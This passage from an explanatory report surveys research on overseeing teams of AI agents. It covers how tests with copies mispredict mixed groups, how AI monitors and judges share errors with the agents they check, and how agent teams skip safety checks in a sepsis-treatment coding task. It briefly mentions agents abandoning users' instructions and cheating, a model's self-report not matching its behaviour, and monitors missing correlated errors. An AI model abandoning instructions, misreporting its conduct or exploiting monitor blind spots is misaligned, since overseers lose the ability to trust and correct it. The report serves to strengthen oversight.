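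Separate agents sometimes do better than a shared one if they have clear rules. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the rate for the shared agents, which did not have these instructions. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams serving four or eight users outperform the shared agent, but the largest teams still did not.

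## How can people oversee agents that misunderstand one another?

The clinic agents in the last section did better once someone gave them clear rules. An overseer has to predict what the agents will do in order to write such rules or notice that something is going wrong. The overseer, human or AI, therefore needs a partner model too, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the agents' models of one another.

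### Testing agents one at a time

Developers often test an agent alone or with copies of itself. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared results from such tests with results from mixed groups. In its game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the final total is below the target of 120, the players may lose everything they kept. The group reaches the target exactly if everyone contributes 2 units every round.

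Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every game, but in only 11 of 30 games when one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent. The Gemini agents gave exactly their fair share, and the Qwen agent usually gave nothing in the last round, which left the pool 2 units short. Groups made up only of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did almost as well as the all-Gemini groups (98%), but the Claude agents tended to give slightly more than their share, so their groups could make up for the Qwen agent's shortfall.

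Tests with copies can also underestimate how well agents will do in mixed groups. Groups of Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games, but five Qwen agents playing with one Grok 4.20 agent reached it in most games, because Grok gave far more than its share.

Other games show similar surprises. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), large models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with their copies and with one another, but every pairing with one smaller model broke down into mutual defection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that most of the 16 models it tested in mixed pairs cooperated no more with other models than with their own copies. The cheating agents in the last section and the lone agents in Diplomacy also behaved or scored very differently when they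 had company.

Testing agents with copies of themselves sometimes gives a fair idea of how a mixed team will perform. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents to play Hanabi. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points when playing with its copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 with its own. The mixed teams scored between the two. But an overseer can't know in advance whether tests with copies will predict how a particular mixed team performs.

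### Expecting human motives

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents wrote short stories and criticised one another's work. They had no guidance on the subject, but several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A teacher who received two stories with that title would suspect copying.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that one writer copied another, and that copying would produce matching titles half the time. If two people would choose the same title independently only once in 10,000 times, a match raises the probability of copying to 99.6%. If two copies of a model would do so 20% of the time, a match raises it only to about 12%. An overseer that applies its model of people to the agents will therefore wrongly accuse them of copying.

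It can also be too lenient. Three agents that hold a contest to settle a dispute look like sensible colleagues, even if two of them have abandoned their users' instructions, as in the case described in an earlier section.

### Relying on what agents report

An overseer who can't watch everything may ask the agents about one another. In the experiment where three agents had conflicting instructions, each would probably have reported sabotage if asked. All three had made the same mistake about motives, so their matching accusations would have been weaker evidence than they seemed. An overseer would learn more by asking for observations, such as which file changed and when, and comparing them with the instructions each agent had received.

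Asking another AI for a second opinion does not always help. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while people's ratings did not. An AI judge's rating could therefore seem to confirm a description that people would reject.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that AI judges also changed their scores for identical work when told that they or another model had produced it. Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution.

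### Should a monitor resemble the agent?

Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another, because people are too slow and expensive to check everything. A monitor similar to the agent may interpret its habits correctly but miss the same errors as the agent, while a dissimilar monitor may catch different errors but flag harmless habits as faults.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the first problem. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, is

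(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question if each picks according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. Subtracting it matters because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on

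0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 65%

of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, since the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

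Differences between models were also useful in training. In another experiment, small models labelled examples for larger ones to learn from, across 12 pairings and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. The researchers then compared 130 models, and the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, AI monitors will become less independent as people rely on them more.

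These results are correlations from exam-style questions rather than from agents at work. The similarity measure also depends on what counts as chance agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that unrelated models can look similar because both get hard questions wrong and easy ones right. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend they found.

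### Is a different family enough?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, support choosing a monitor that is unlike the agent it checks. They had models check their own and other models' solutions, and measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers were more likely to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own.

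A later study challenges the idea that a different family is enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same true and false claims. If two monitors wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)].

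The researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit can be so small. Suppose two monitors from one family each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Replacing one with an equally accurate monitor from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the new monitor accepts 30% of false claims and the correlation is still 0.26, 10.8% get past both, which is more than with the original pair.

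The two studies may disagree because they tested different tasks. Lu and colleagues' checkers read another model's solution, and may have been more likely to accept reasoning like their own. Gorbett and colleagues' models judged short fixed claims that none of them had written. Using a checker from a different model family could therefore matter more for reviewing an agent's explanations than for checking facts.

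Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5. Even a different kind of system can fail in the same places. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised grading model and found that the language models repeated nearly all its confident errors.

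An overseer can check two monitors for shared errors without knowing the right answer by asking both about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both monitors accept both claims, they share an error. But the check can't reveal an error if the monitors consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

There is less evidence about dissimilar monitors that misread normal behavior. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge had erred. A monitor could similarly penalize a convention it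 doesn't know, such as the finesse in Hanabi, but none of these studies tested this.

An overseer should therefore choose a monitor by measuring its errors on the kind of work it will check, including unusual but harmless work. The overseer could also use a monitor dissimilar to the agent being checked to raise alarms, and a similar one to suggest what convention might explain the behaviour. A person would then check that explanation against the results, since the similar monitor might excuse a real fault.

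### Should agents act like people so that people can predict them?

People have a lifetime of practice at predicting other people, so they may find humanlike agents easier to oversee. The essay *AI & Humans* (2026) argues that some ways of managing human teams may also work for AI teams, because developers have modelled AI agents on people.

A KL penalty can keep an agent's behaviour familiar, but it limits the average difference from human behaviour, and an overseer may care more about rare events. Suppose people wait at a junction 70% of the time and go 30% of the time, while an agent goes 99% of the time. With the form of penalty used in piKL, the agent's penalty is 1.14 times the penalty weight. If another agent copies people perfectly except that, once in every hundred decisions, it does something a person would do once in a million, its penalty is only 0.08 times the weight. The second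 agent is penalised much less, even though its rare actions may be the ones an overseer most needs to predict.

People can also trust an agent too much because its manner is familiar. Huynh and colleagues asked their models, in separate conversations, whether contributing to the pool or keeping everything would pay more at different levels of risk. Three of the five models mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. Someone who heard their answers would probably have expected them to play sensibly too.

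Group averages can be just as misleading. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of language-model agents can cooperate about as much as human groups, even though the agents vary less than people do. An overseer who relies on this resemblance may expect a few independent-minded members to resist a bad decision when there are none. Both studies show how people's trust could be misplaced, but neither measured that trust, so they can't show how often this happens.

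Copying people can also mean copying their faults. The most realistic driving imitator described in an earlier section caused more collisions than cars trained with rewards and a little human data. That result suggests that an agent should follow human conventions where others depend on them, but not imitate human mistakes. For people to oversee it, the agent would also need to be predictable when it departs from human behaviour, for example by always stopping when it is unsure who has right of way. The driving studies measured collisions and realism, so they don't show whether people could predict such a car better.

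### Why teams of agents check less

AI teams do show one familiar human fault, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, partly because each can assume that someone else will act.

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents were better than single agents at meeting business goals but less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why. In its main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

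It could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them without treating anyone else would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

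The teams often failed to check the finished program. Programmers tested their own parts, but teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had found it. An agent that saw a fault in someone else's part might ignore it or leave it to others. The agents may have copied this weakness from humans, but developers also train models to stay within their assigned task, which could explain it.

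The researchers tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Another was a safety document setting out what the whole program had to achieve, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the share of sepsis cases caught, across all five models. The last column shows how much of the gain remained after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

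| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain not explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Checking and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage and most of the safety lead's benefit. The document hardly changed how often teams tested the program, but seems to have made the programmers more cautious. This difference may be why the safety lead and the document worked best together. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably help either.

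The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, but they could only observe whether agents checked their work. They also used a Claude model to look for these behaviours in transcripts from other Claude models, and gave it each run's final result beforehand. The model had to support each finding with a quotation, but it may still have missed some of the same things the agents missed. The sepsis scores came from known diagnoses, but they reward caution rather than skill, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case.

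In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The single agent's advantage was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12–17 points for the other models. Checking and fixing explained less of this advantage than in the first task, only 16%, and that share was not statistically significant. A safety lead alone added 1.5 points, the document alone added 5.3, and both together added 8.5, while using a single agent instead of a team added 12.4.

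Giving one agent clear responsibility and the power to act on it is therefore a sensible default, especially alongside a written statement of what the whole system must do. But each of these teams used a single Claude model. In a mixed team, a safety lead would also have to understand agents with unfamiliar conventions.

### Testing the mixture

An overseer could test for these problems with a cross-play table. Each row would be a different mix of agents, from all of one type to all of another. The overseer would run every mix many times and record how well the group did the task, how often the monitor raised a false alarm, and how many real problems it missed.

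In this invented example, eight robots share a warehouse. Some learned from records of human workers and the rest learned by self-play. Monitor A also learned from records of human workers, while monitor B uses the same model as the self-play robots. Each row covers 100 shifts.

| Self-play robots | Shifts finished on time | Shifts with a real problem | A: missed problems | A: false alarms | B: missed problems | B: false alarms |
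|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 95 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| 2 of 8 | 78 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 6 of 8 | 82 | 16 | 4 | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 of 8 | 96 | 5 | 1 | 38 | 4 | 2 |

With two self-play robots, only 78 shifts in 100 finish on time. Someone who tested each type separately would expect about 95 whatever the mix, because each type works well alone.

Which monitor is better also depends on the mix of robots. Suppose a missed problem costs $500 and a false alarm wastes $100 of someone's time. With eight self-play robots, monitor A's errors cost $4,300 and monitor B's cost $2,200. With two self-play robots, A's errors cost $4,200 and B's cost $5,700. With eight self-play robots, only 4 of A's 42 alarms are real, so the person who receives them might start to ignore them all.

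To count missed problems, the overseer has to know where they are, for example by planting faults or using tasks with known answers. Using another AI judge to count them could hide errors that the judge and the monitor share. The tests should also include harmless but unfamiliar conventions, or they will understate false alarms. They should cover agents of each type from several training runs, because agents from different runs can learn different conventions. The table should also record who is responsible for what, since changing one programmer's role changed the sepsis teams' results. If people will oversee the system, they should take the same test as the AI monitors.

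The number of possible mixes grows quickly with the number of agent types. With eight places to fill, two types allow nine mixes and five types allow 495. Huynh and colleagues kept their version manageable by mixing only two models at a time. They tested ten pairs of models at three levels of risk, giving the first model one to five of the six places. They ran ten games for each combination, or 1,500 in all.

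Ten games give only a rough estimate. A group with a true success rate of 70% has about a 92% chance of succeeding in five to nine of them. A developer could start with a few games for every likely mix of types, then run many more wherever the group does much worse than expected from separate tests of each type.
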